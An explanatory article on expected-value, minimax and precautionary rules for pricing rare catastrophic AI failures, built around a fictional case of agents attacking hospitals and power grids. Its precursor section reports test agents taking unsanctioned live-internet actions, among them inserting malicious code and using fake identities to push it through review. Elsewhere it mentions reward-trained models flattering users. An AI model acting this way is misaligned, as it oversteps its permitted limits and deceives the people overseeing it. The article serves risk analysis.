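# Expected-value and worst-case decision rules for pricing severe AI failures

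## What is being decided when a costly control guards against a rare AI disaster?

Decision rules for severe AI failures are methods for working out how much to spend on preventing a disaster that an AI system will probably never cause. A severe failure here means an AI system's act or malfunction that causes mass deaths or losses of comparable size. The developers who train AI models, the deployers who use them, and the regulators who can make either take more care all have to weigh a certain, immediate cost against an enormous loss that most likely won't happen.

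The decision-maker usually has more options than buying a safeguard or going without. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of how well existing risk-management practice fits the most capable general-purpose AI systems, lists deployment, delay, restriction and additional mitigation as typical alternatives. Comparing them requires the chance of the failure under each option, the size of the loss if it happens, the cost of the control, and the benefit that a more cautious option gives up. How to use those quantities to reach a decision is less settled. Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of decision method among the field's open problems, and they note, following an international standard on risk assessment, that cost-benefit analysis copes badly with high uncertainty and with harms that cannot be quantified.

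### A fictional case

A fictional company wants to run AI agents for one year. These agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The company has given the model ordinary safety training and wonders whether that is enough. All the numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for a real system.

The severe failure in question is an attack by the agents on hospital and power systems that kills 1,000 people. At $10 million per death, the loss comes to $10 billion. Most likely the safety training works as intended, and then the chance of such an attack during the year is 0.1 percent, or 1 in 1,000. The company gives this possibility a weight of 0.8. The remaining weight of 0.2 goes to the possibility that the training has not carried over to the new situations the agents will meet, in which case the chance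 is 3 percent. The mean is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.08% + 0.60% = 0.68%.

Nearly nine-tenths of that mean comes from the possibility the company considers less likely. An analyst who reported only the more likely value would understate the mean by a factor of almost seven.

The company can deploy the agents with safety training alone. It can add network isolation, which cuts the agents off from outside systems, costs $50 million a year and reduces the chance of an attack by 90 percent. Or it can decline to deploy them, which eliminates that chance but forfeits $500 million in benefits.

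| Option | Certain cost for the year | Chance of attack if the training carries over | Chance if it does not | Mean chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with safety training only | none | 0.1% | 3% | 0.68% |
| Deploy behind network isolation | $50 million | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.068% |
| Do not deploy | $500 million forgone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forfeited $500 million belongs in the cost column because it is a benefit the company gives up, even though no money leaves its account. The table leaves out the money already spent on safety training, since that money is gone under every option.

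The case is much simpler than any real decision. The attack either kills 1,000 people or doesn't happen. The $50 million has to cover every cost of isolation, including the work that agents can no longer do without outside connections. The $10 billion loss counts only deaths, not injuries, damaged equipment or days without electricity.

### Safety training and hard technical controls

Safety training is meant to make a model disinclined to cause harm. Developers usually adjust an already trained model with demonstrations of good behaviour, or with feedback on its answers from people or other AI systems. This targets the model's dispositions, so its effect depends on how the model behaves in situations the training did not cover.

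Plenty of evidence shows that the effect can fail to carry over. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which language models behave less safely in languages with little available text, and a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Training can also teach the wrong behavior, as when models that developers reward for human approval tend to flatter users at the expense of the truth. Most of this evidence concerns people tricking a model into helping with something harmful, so it bears only indirectly on whether an agent would attack a hospital unprompted, and it can't supply a figure like the 3 percent in the fictional case. But it makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that training which looked good in testing will fail elsewhere.

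A hard technical control is a limit outside the model, such as network isolation or restricted permissions, that is meant to hold however the model behaves. An agent with no route to a hospital's network cannot attack the hospital over that network, however badly the agent's training has gone. Some safeguards outside the model are not hard in this sense. For example, many developers run a second AI model that flags danger in the first one's inputs and outputs, but this monitor can miss things for the same sorts of reasons that safety training fails.

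Hard controls can fail too, which is why isolation in the fictional case removes only 90 percent of the chance. Someone may leave a connection open by mistake, or an agent may find a route that the engineers overlooked. It also matters whether the two safeguards fail independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying those chances gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but a single fire or maintenance mistake could disable them all at once. The table above contains a similar assumption, that isolation is equally effective whether or not the training has worked. But an agent that is inclined to attack may also be more inclined to look for a way out.

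### Known chances and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists call a decision one "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are known, and one "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only partly known. (Engineers and safety analysts often use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk points out that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice and coins assumed to be fair. Outside the textbook, treating a probability as known simplifies the problem, often sensibly. Engineers have long records of how frequently a standard component breaks, so treating the recorded frequency as the true one does little harm. There is much less reason to treat an expert's estimate for a new type of component as known, and the same is true of an estimate of the chance that a new AI agent will attack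 a power grid.

A decision involves deep uncertainty when no single probability for an outcome has good support. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines the term more broadly, to cover cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which probabilities describe it, or how to value the possible outcomes. A decision about AI agents can involve all three at once. Researchers disagree about when safety training carries over, and therefore about the chance of an attack, and people who agree about both may still value the lives at stake differently.

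The fictional case falls between the two situations. Someone who trusts the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 can compute the mean of 0.68 percent and treat the decision as one under risk. A colleague may reply that the weights are guesses by people who have never been able to check such guesses against outcomes, and commit only to a chance between 0.1 and 3 percent, a thirtyfold range. The two disagree about whether a guess of this quality should go into a calculation, even though they agree on the facts about the agents, and more careful calculation will not settle that disagreement.

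### What it means to price a failure

Pricing a failure means finding the most one should spend in advance to avoid it. This price is not compensation for the victims, and it does not mean that the failure would be acceptable if somebody paid enough.

Any such price needs a figure for the loss, and where the loss is mostly deaths, governments generally start from the value of a statistical life. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would prevent one death on average, and the group would pay $10 million in total for it, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. EPA warns against reading this figure as what people would pay to save a particular person from certain death. Economists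 estimate the real figures from the trade-offs people make between money and safety, such as buying smoke detectors or taking a dangerous job for higher pay.

The $10 million in the fictional case is a round number and slightly low by current American practice. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts are supposed to update to the year of their analysis. At the transportation department's figure, the attack would cost $14.2 billion instead of $10 billion. That difference is small compared with the thirtyfold range in the chance of the attack.

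The practice of putting a money value on health and safety is itself disputed. In January 2026 EPA stopped doing so for the health benefits of cutting air pollution while it considered other techniques. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* reports that the agency argued its earlier cost-benefit comparisons had conveyed too much certainty, and that critics accused it of valuing human life at nothing. A month later the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the subject and returned to its earlier method, partly because the newer one appeared to inflate benefits to justify regulation.

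The value of a statistical life may also be a poor fit for the fictional attack, because it comes from small changes in risk spread over many people. The risk to each person is small in the attack too. If the hospitals and power stations serve ten million people, each of them has a chance of less than one in a million of dying in the attack that year. But in EPA's example the group can expect about one death fewer in a typical year, whereas the attack would cause no deaths in almost every year and then 1,000 together. Multiplying $10 million by 1,000 assumes that it makes no difference whether the deaths come together or one at a time. Many people would reject that assumption, since a society that loses 1,000 people and its power supply in one day also loses some of its ability to cope.

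### Whose price?

The $10 billion is a loss to the public. The company may correctly calculate a different figure for itself, because it would bear only its share of the damage through fines, payments to victims and lost customers. Its owners ordinarily can't lose more than the company is worth, so if it is worth less than $10 billion, other people will bear part of the loss however the courts rule. A purely self-interested company would leave that part out of its figure.

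A hospital that uses the agents has a stronger commercial reason to pay for the safety of its own patients than for the safety of patients elsewhere. People who never bought anything from the company but depend on the same power grid bear much of the danger and receive little of the $500 million.

There is limited evidence that people's concern for each other makes the public's price the highest. The EPA Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, agreed that what people would pay to reduce everyone's risk can differ from what they would pay to reduce their own. But it judged the research too undeveloped to support an adjustment for concern about others, and recommended that EPA use both kinds of estimate without distinguishing between them.

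Adding up everyone's gains and losses doesn't resolve the conflict. A policy passes the standard benefit-cost test if its total benefits exceed its total costs, so that the winners could in principle compensate the losers. The test doesn't require them to do so, and EPA says policy-makers need other information about who gains and who loses. A regulator who applies such a test to the company's agents therefore still has to decide whether a benefit to some people can justify a danger to others.

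### Five ways to decide

Most of the theory starts from expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into three parts: a number for how good or bad each consequence is, a probability for each event, and a rule to choose the option with the best probability-weighted average. Critics have attacked each part. Two of their objections matter a good deal for rare disasters: that the evidence may not support precise probabilities, and that a reasonable person may care about more than the average.

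Five rules, or families of rules, are the main candidates for a decision like the company's.

- To minimise expected cost, multiply each possible loss by its probability, add the cost of the control, and take the option with the smallest total.
- A decision-maker with a risk-averse utility function treats very large losses as more than proportionally bad, and so will pay something above the average loss to avoid them.
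- Minimax rules set probabilities aside and compare the options by their worst possible loss or, in the version called minimax regret, by the largest amount by which each could fall short of the best choice in hindsight.
- Precautionary rules permit or require protection against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the harm will occur.
- Tolerability limits forbid an activity above a certain level of risk whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases, and below that level the British ALARP test ("as low as reasonably practicable") obliges the operator to keep reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

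These rules need different information. Minimising expected cost requires a probability, such as the 0.68 percent. Using a risk-averse utility function requires a probability too, along with a stated degree of risk aversion. Minimax requires only a list of possible outcomes and their costs, although somebody has to decide what belongs on the list. A precautionary rule requires a threshold for how much evidence of a threat is enough to trigger it. A tolerability limit requires the highest chance of killing 1,000 people that anyone may impose on the public, which is not in the table and is hardly a number for the company to choose by itself.

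## How well can the chance and size of a severe AI failure be estimated?

The chances of 0.1 and 3 percent in the fictional case are not based on data. A real company would have to estimate such figures. An insurer can work out how often houses burn down from records of past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI agents attacking hospitals and power stations. The company can instead test its agents, study incidents that stopped short of disaster, estimate the chance of each step towards a disaster and combine them, or ask experts, forecasters and insurers for their judgement.

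### Testing without a failure

The most direct way to estimate the chance of failure is to run the agents many times and count the failures. For a severe failure, the count will almost certainly be zero, which is compatible with many different chances. Under the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of failure per run is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, when n is above 30.

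The 3 in the bound 3/n comes from the chance of n clean runs in a row. If each run fails independently with chance p, that chance is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so if p were larger than 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

Suppose the company's agents will do a million runs in a year, and the company wants to show that the chance of an attack in that time is at most 0.1 percent. The chance per run must then be at most about one in a billion. Bringing 3/n that low takes about three billion clean runs, 3,000 times as many as the company plans for the whole year. At ten cents a run, the test would cost $300 million, six times the price of network isolation.

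The company would learn very little from a cheaper test of a million runs. If every run is clean, the ceiling is 3 in a million per run, and at that rate an attack during the year would be 95 percent likely. The company's own estimate would also barely change, because a clean result is 99.9 percent likely if the safety training has carried over and 97 percent likely if it hasn't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, a clean result lowers the probability that the training failed from 0.2 to about 0.195, and the mean chance of an attack from 0.68 to 0.67 percent.

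Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Aircraft requirements can be as strict as about one failure in a billion hours, but random testing can feasibly measure failure rates only down to about one in 10,000. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* argues that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

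The 3/n ceiling is the highest chance that fits comfortably with a clean record of n trials, and the actual chance may be far lower. A company that used the ceiling as the mean in an expected-cost calculation would overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such ceilings compounds the overstatement.

One way to learn more from each test is to measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for requests such as how to make a dangerous chemical. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the thousandth try, so they computed the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They then fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to a larger number of requests. Their forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within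 a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of misuse cases.

This method improves on counting failures in tests that find none, but it assumes that the requests in testing resemble those in deployment. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that its forecasts can be sensitive to the particular test set. It also works best when the harmful behaviour is a short piece of text whose probability a researcher can compute. An attack on a power grid might take an agent hundreds of steps, with no single answer whose probability could be measured.

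### Why copies of one model fail together

The rule of three requires independent runs under the conditions of actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption in defining reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without failure when tasks are drawn independently from a fixed pattern of use.

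Copies of one model don't satisfy this assumption well. They have the same training and parameters, so an instruction or situation that leads one copy to do harm will probably lead others to do it too.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, describe a simple case of a shared cause. Suppose 1 percent of deployments have a hidden condition, such as a flaw in a software update, and every harmful attempt succeeds in those deployments and fails in all others. An analyst who tests each step of a two-step attack in fresh deployments will find that each succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the analyst treats the steps as independent, they will estimate the whole attack's chance of success at 1 in 10,000. The actual chance is 1 in 100, because both steps succeed whenever the hidden condition is present.

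For the same reason, even three billion clean test runs don't show how the agents will behave after an update that arrives once testing has ended. A cause shared by many agents can also make the loss larger, because operators who could cope with one agent attacking a power station may not cope with 10,000 doing so in the same hour.

Estimates of how strongly safety-layer failures are correlated are still mostly guesswork. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) considers a caregiver robot whose three safety layers partly depend on one language model. It assigns each pair of layers a 2 percent chance of failing together, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 percent if they failed independently, but these numbers are illustrative rather than measured.

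### What precursor events add

Safety engineers also study precursors, events that could have led to a disaster but did not. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found several in its own work. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs that tested how well seven models could hack simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human reviewer refused the code, and the investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

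This is better evidence about the fictional company's problem than the jailbreaks in the previous section, because nobody asked the agents to deceive or attack anyone outside the test. AISI had not told them to stay away from real people, partly because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. Someone who thought safety training was very unlikely to fail in new situations should probably now consider it more likely.

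But the company cannot apply the 8 percent rate (10 runs in 122) to its own agents. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

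Much more would have to happen before an act of this kind caused 1,000 deaths. The agent would have to find a route to hospital or power systems, get past their defences and do enough damage to stop them working. Staff would have to fail to restore them in time, and people would have to die as a result. The test provides some evidence about whether an agent will begin such an effort and a little about whether people will catch it. AISI judged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The test provides no example of network isolation failing. The agents used an internet connection that the testers had given them and, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out, did not break out of their sandboxes.

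### Building the chance from steps

Analysts can try to fill the gap with a stepwise risk model. They list the steps that lead to the disaster, estimate the chance of each one given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those chances together. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used similar methods. Ziosi and colleagues cite recent proposals to adapt these methods to the most capable AI systems, but describe the application so far as comparatively limited.

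Analysts can estimate the chance of a disaster by multiplying the chances of the steps leading to it. They may have evidence about some of the steps even when they have none about the whole disaster, but errors multiply too. Suppose an agent has begun to attack and four more steps must succeed before anybody dies. An analyst who gives each step a 1 in 10 chance gets 1 in 10,000, while a colleague who gives each step a 1 in 3 chance gets 1 in 81. They might consider their disagreement about any one step modest, but their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

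Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that much can depend on what an agent loses when it fails. They study tests that divide a dangerous task into steps, start the agent from a prepared position at each step, and measure whether it can complete that step. Their example is a published test in which two of Google's early Gemini models attempted each step of a four-step task ten times and failed every time.

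Those forty failures imply, with 97.5 percent confidence, that the agent's chance of success at each step is at most about 9 percent. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that is at most 0.09⁴, or slightly less than 1 in 15,000, for each fresh start. The chance of completing the task then stays below 1 percent for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. (A more exact computer calculation raises this to 185.) But if the agent keeps its progress after each failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same test record supports a chance below 1 percent for only 10 attempts.

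An agent on a company's servers can often save its work, so the less reassuring figure may be more relevant. Both figures also rest on the assumption that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared positions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test doesn't check this assumption, and they cite evidence that tests of this type can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

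Even a perfect estimate of this kind covers only the steps up to the agent completing the task. To estimate the chance of a severe failure, the analyst also needs the chance that an agent would attempt the task at all, that the defences would fail, and that people would die. These steps have the least data. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about rare and novel catastrophes in general: estimates of their risk rest on debatable assumptions or carry great uncertainty, and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear line. A stepwise model is still worth building, if only because two people who disagree about the total can use it to find which step they disagree about.

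### Expert surveys and forecasts

Where data run out, analysts ask experts. Surveys of AI researchers about catastrophe have typically asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction, often with a distant deadline or none. The answers are hard to turn into the number the company needs. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5 percent. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about 0.07 percent a year for the whole world. The company can't work out from this figure how much of the danger comes from its own agents, or how likely a smaller disaster that kills 1,000 people is. Researchers also read the same papers and talk to each other, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent experts would be.

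Structured elicitation, in which an interviewer takes experts through precisely worded questions, can at least correct vague wording. Abaluck (2026) gives examples of precise questions in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. He proposes that forecasting programs with access to AI companies' code and research notes should estimate the chance of specific disasters, and that high estimates should trigger regulatory oversight. Each question must specify the circumstances, the event and its severity, the deadline, the place, and the AI model's role in causing the harm. One sample question concerns an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, after a particular model goes on general release without enhanced safeguards.

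Forecasters have a track record, which most experts lack. Abaluck compares forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this measure, the best language models in 2025–26 were about as accurate as the median member of the public, but still less accurate than superforecasters, people with a proven record of good forecasts.

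A good score on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare events. If the true chance of an attack is 0.1 percent, a forecaster who always says 3 percent will score worse than a perfect one by only about 0.0008 on average. Abaluck finds a gap of 0.015, nearly twenty times as large, between two language models unremarkable by current standards. So the company could not use past scores to choose between a forecaster who says 0.1 percent and one who says 3 percent, even though its decision to buy isolation might depend on which one it believes.

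Abaluck proposes testing forecasters on related events that happen more often, such as security incidents short of disaster. This should help weed out bad forecasters, but someone who predicts small incidents well may not know how often a small incident becomes a large one.

Forecasting a disaster is also different from forecasting a safeguard's effect on it. The company needs to know the chance of an attack both with and without isolation. Abaluck accepts that such comparisons matter more for a decision, but he prefers to ask about the disaster under current plans because the comparisons depend heavily on the details of each safeguard. A regulator could therefore learn from his forecasts that some action is needed, but not which one.

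### Insurance underwriting

An insurer has a reason to estimate carefully because it loses money if it sets its premium too low. If it charges $2 million a year for a policy that pays either $100 million or nothing, and expects to make a profit, it presumably thinks the chance of paying is below 2 percent. Its actual estimate may be well below that, because the premium must also cover its own costs and the strain of a very large claim. The premium reflects only the losses the policy covers, up to its limit, so the premium for a $100 million policy is little help in estimating the rest of a $10 billion loss.

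With AI, underwriters also don't know which events to insure against. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. An analyst who relies on past losses covers only the first group. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios, that underwriters attach a chance and a loss to each one, and that decision-makers combine the results. Repeating the process would move more events from the unimagined group into the imagined one.

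One model for estimating the size of a severe AI failure is an exercise in American terrorism insurance. In the 2024 version, insurers had to suppose that a car bomb containing radioactive caesium had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the southwest, and estimate the resulting property damage, lost business and workers' compensation claims. This is a good way to estimate the size of a loss, but it doesn't estimate the chance of an explosion, because the scenario assumes that one has happened.

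Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the chance of a failure as well, and recommend that the underwriters be independent of the scenario writers. That seems wise, because a detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one even though every added detail makes it less probable. But an underwriter with no AI claims to learn from is in much the same position as any other expert. Carpenter and colleagues claim only to offer a more systematic way of thinking about the deep uncertainty, not to remove it.

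### The size of the loss

The loss in the fictional case is 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. The price per death is probably the best-supported number in the case, and the number of deaths is much less certain. An average of 1,000 deaths could describe an attack that always kills 1,000 people, or one that usually kills nobody but kills 100,000 one time in a hundred. Losses of the second kind may have a fat tail, meaning that extreme cases can dominate the average. The difference between these attacks matters to somebody who cares about the worst case, but not to somebody who cares only about the average.

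Economic damage could easily exceed the value placed on the deaths. If a ten-day power cut stopped work worth $200 a day for each of ten million people, it would cost $20 billion, twice the figure in the fictional case. The true cost might be smaller, because people would make up some of the lost work later, or larger if the cut damaged equipment that takes months to replace. The economic loss is easier to estimate than the chance of the attack because engineers and insurers have experience of long power cuts from storms and other causes.

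Other harms have no agreed price. Raman and colleagues include damage to human rights, greater inequality and unwelcome changes in social values among the severe harms that AI could cause. After an attack on hospitals, people might lose trust in hospitals, or a government might respond with permanent surveillance. An analyst can invent a price for such harms, but the result then depends on a number that few people have reason to accept. Leaving them out prices them at zero, which is no easier to defend. Listing them beside the total is usually better, because decision-makers then at least have to consider them. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend adding qualitative assessments to the numbers, and setting limits with a safety margin for errors in the estimates.

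### Which estimates each rule can use

These gaps affect some rules more than others. Test runs without failures can give an upper bound on the chance of failure. This bound is a poor substitute for the mean chance needed to calculate expected cost, but it is suitable for comparison with a tolerability limit. A precursor event can't provide a mean either, but it may be enough to trigger a precautionary rule.

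| Rule | Information about the chance | Information about the loss | Most useful sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected cost | Mean chance under each option | Average loss, with a price | Stepwise models, forecasts and underwriting, revised by tests |
| Risk-averse utility | Chance of each size of loss | Full range of losses, with a price | The same, plus detailed scenarios |
| Minimax | None | Largest loss under each option | Detailed scenarios |
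| Minimax regret | None | Loss under each option in every situation considered | Detailed scenarios and the cost of each control |
| Precautionary rules | Enough evidence to treat the threat as serious | Rough severity | Precursor events and expert judgement |
| Tolerability limits and ALARP | Upper limit on the chance; for ALARP, also the reduction each control brings | Number of deaths; for ALARP, also a price | Clean test runs, if the limit is loose enough for testing to reach |

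A company that can't settle on one mean can keep the whole range from 0.1 to 3 percent and check whether the rule it favours gives the same result at both ends.

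## What does minimising expected cost recommend, and when does it mislead?

To minimise expected cost, the fictional company should buy isolation only if the chance of an attack is above the break-even probability. It should therefore buy isolation at 3 percent, the top of its range, but not at 0.1 percent, the bottom.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the chance of the failure during the year without the control, L the loss, C the cost of the control and r the share of the chance that the control removes. The expected cost is pL without the control and C + (1 − r)pL with it. The control is the cheaper option when

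C + (1 − r)pL < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(rL).

The break-even probability is therefore p* = C/(rL). For isolation, it is $50 million divided by 0.9 × $10 billion, or 0.56 percent.

| Chance of attack without isolation | Expected cost with safety training only | Expected cost behind isolation | Cost of not deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $51 million | $500 million |
| 0.68% (the mean) | $68 million | $56.8 million | $500 million |
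| 3% | $300 million | $80 million | $500 million |

Declining to deploy is never the cheapest option in the table. The expected cost of deploying behind isolation would exceed $500 million only if the chance of an attack were above 45 percent.

The company doesn't need to know p exactly to use the formula. It only needs to know which side of 0.56 percent p is on. The break-even point also moves in predictable ways. If the attack caused a $20 billion power cut on top of the deaths, p* would fall to 0.19 percent. If isolation cost twice as much, p* would double. (The disproportion factor in British safety law also lowers the break-even point, by letting a control cost more than its expected benefit.)

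### Why the rule needs the mean

The company thinks the chance of an attack is most likely 0.1 percent, and at that level isolation is a waste of money. But the mean is 0.68 percent, so under the rule the company should buy isolation.

An example with 1,000 companies in the same position shows why the mean is the right number. The training has carried over at 800 of them and failed at the other 200, and nobody can tell which. Without isolation, they should expect 0.8 attacks from the first group and 6 from the second, for a total expected loss of $68 billion. Isolation at all 1,000 costs $50 billion and reduces the expected loss to $6.8 billion. If every company used the most likely value instead of the mean, they would all refuse isolation and together be $11.2 billion worse off in expectation.

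Putting the mean chance into the formula works only if isolation removes the same share of the chance in both situations. Suppose that agents whose training has failed also look harder for a way out, so that isolation stops only half of their attacks. It then reduces the chance by 0.09 percentage points with a weight of 0.8 and by 1.5 points with a weight of 0.2, an average of 0.37 points. That reduction is worth $37 million, so the company should not spend $50 million on isolation. The rule requires the mean reduction in the chance, which the company can't calculate from the mean chance alone.

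### How much should a country spend?

A government can usually choose how much to spend, and by the same reasoning, it should keep spending until the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this rule to the risk that AI causes human extinction.

Suppose each person spends x on reducing this risk, the chance of extinction is δ, and each person's life is worth V. At the best level of spending, one more dollar lowers δV by one dollar. Multiplying through by x gives x = ηδV, where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Dividing by a person's yearly consumption, c, gives

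x/c = η × δ × V/c.

The full equation also discounts the future and converts utility into money. Jones cautiously assumes that a 1 percent increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level, so η is 0.01, and that the risk is 1 percent over two decades. Jones also values a life at $10 million, about 180 times average American consumption of $56,000. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP.

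The full model gives a much larger answer. In its baseline, the extinction risk is again 1 percent, but no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and the country can spend over ten years. The best amount is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Most of the increase from 1.8 to 15.8 percent comes from assuming that spending is more effective. At the baseline optimum, η is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious value. Jones chose illustrative inputs for this value and tried a wide range of them, because there is no good evidence on how much a dollar of safety work reduces extinction risk. The fictional company is better placed because its engineers can at least test whether isolation holds.

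To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them.

The 8.1 percent is an average of the best amounts to spend in each simulation, where the government is assumed to know the true values. A government that doesn't know them has to choose a single amount that does best on average across all the possible values, and this could be higher or lower than 8.1 percent. The simulations do support the claim that spending something is worthwhile under most of the assumptions tried.

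Jones also derives a condition for spending nothing: the first dollar must save less than $1 worth of expected lives. In the baseline, it saves about $3 worth. The lives at stake in the removable part of the risk are worth 60 percent of a year's GDP, and multiplying this by the ten years available and by the one-half effectiveness of spending gives 3. The figure would fall below 1 if spending were one-fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

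The paper opens with a comparison to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones acknowledges there is little reason to think this was the right amount, so the comparison mainly shows that societies will accept costs on this scale.

### How much risk could the benefits of AI justify?

The spending calculation assumes that AI development goes ahead. A harder decision is whether to go ahead at all when the technology might make everyone rich or kill everyone. Two sets of economists apply much the same method to this decision and reach very different answers.

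*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over the main decisions in the economy. With probability p, the AI is misaligned and humanity dies out at once. Otherwise, consumption grows by 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. A planner who maximises expected welfare accepts the gamble if (1 − p) times welfare with aligned AI exceeds welfare without AI. In the baseline, the planner accepts only if p is below 0.28 percent.

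*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023 working paper; journal version 2024) considers how much extinction risk a planner would accept to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner would accept an immediate risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halves yearly mortality, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29 percent.

| Assumption or result | Growiec and Prettner | Jones |
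|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth with AI | 30% | 10% |
| Yearly growth without AI | 1.75% | 2% |
| Risk aversion | 1.5 | 2 |
| Value of a year of life | about 430 times yearly consumption (implied) | 6 times yearly consumption |
| Highest acceptable risk, mortality unchanged | 0.28% | 4.9% |
| Highest acceptable risk, mortality halved | not calculated | 29% |

Growth and risk aversion can't explain why 0.28 percent is so much lower than 4.9 percent. Faster growth makes the gamble more attractive, and so does lower risk aversion, because extra wealth then loses its value more slowly. Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth and lower risk aversion than Jones does, so the planner in their model should accept more risk than the planner in Jones's.

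The main cause is the value assigned to a year of life. Jones sets it at six times yearly consumption, by spreading a $10 million life over 40 remaining years and dividing by consumption of about $40,000. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the value follows from the utility function and the starting level of consumption. They start from today's consumption, measured in multiples of bare subsistence, and their published results fit a starting level of about 47,000. With their utility function, a year of life at consumption C is worth 2(√C − 1) times yearly consumption, which is about 430 times when C is 47,000. People at that level already have 99.5 percent of the utility that unlimited wealth could give them, so they have a great deal to lose from extinction and almost nothing to gain from growth.

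Valuing a year of life at six times annual consumption in Growiec and Prettner's model, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. That value is closer to what people pay for safety in practice. At 430 times consumption, a year of an average American's life would be worth about $17 million, more than US agencies generally use for a whole life. The 0.28 percent limit is therefore much stricter than the agencies' values would support.

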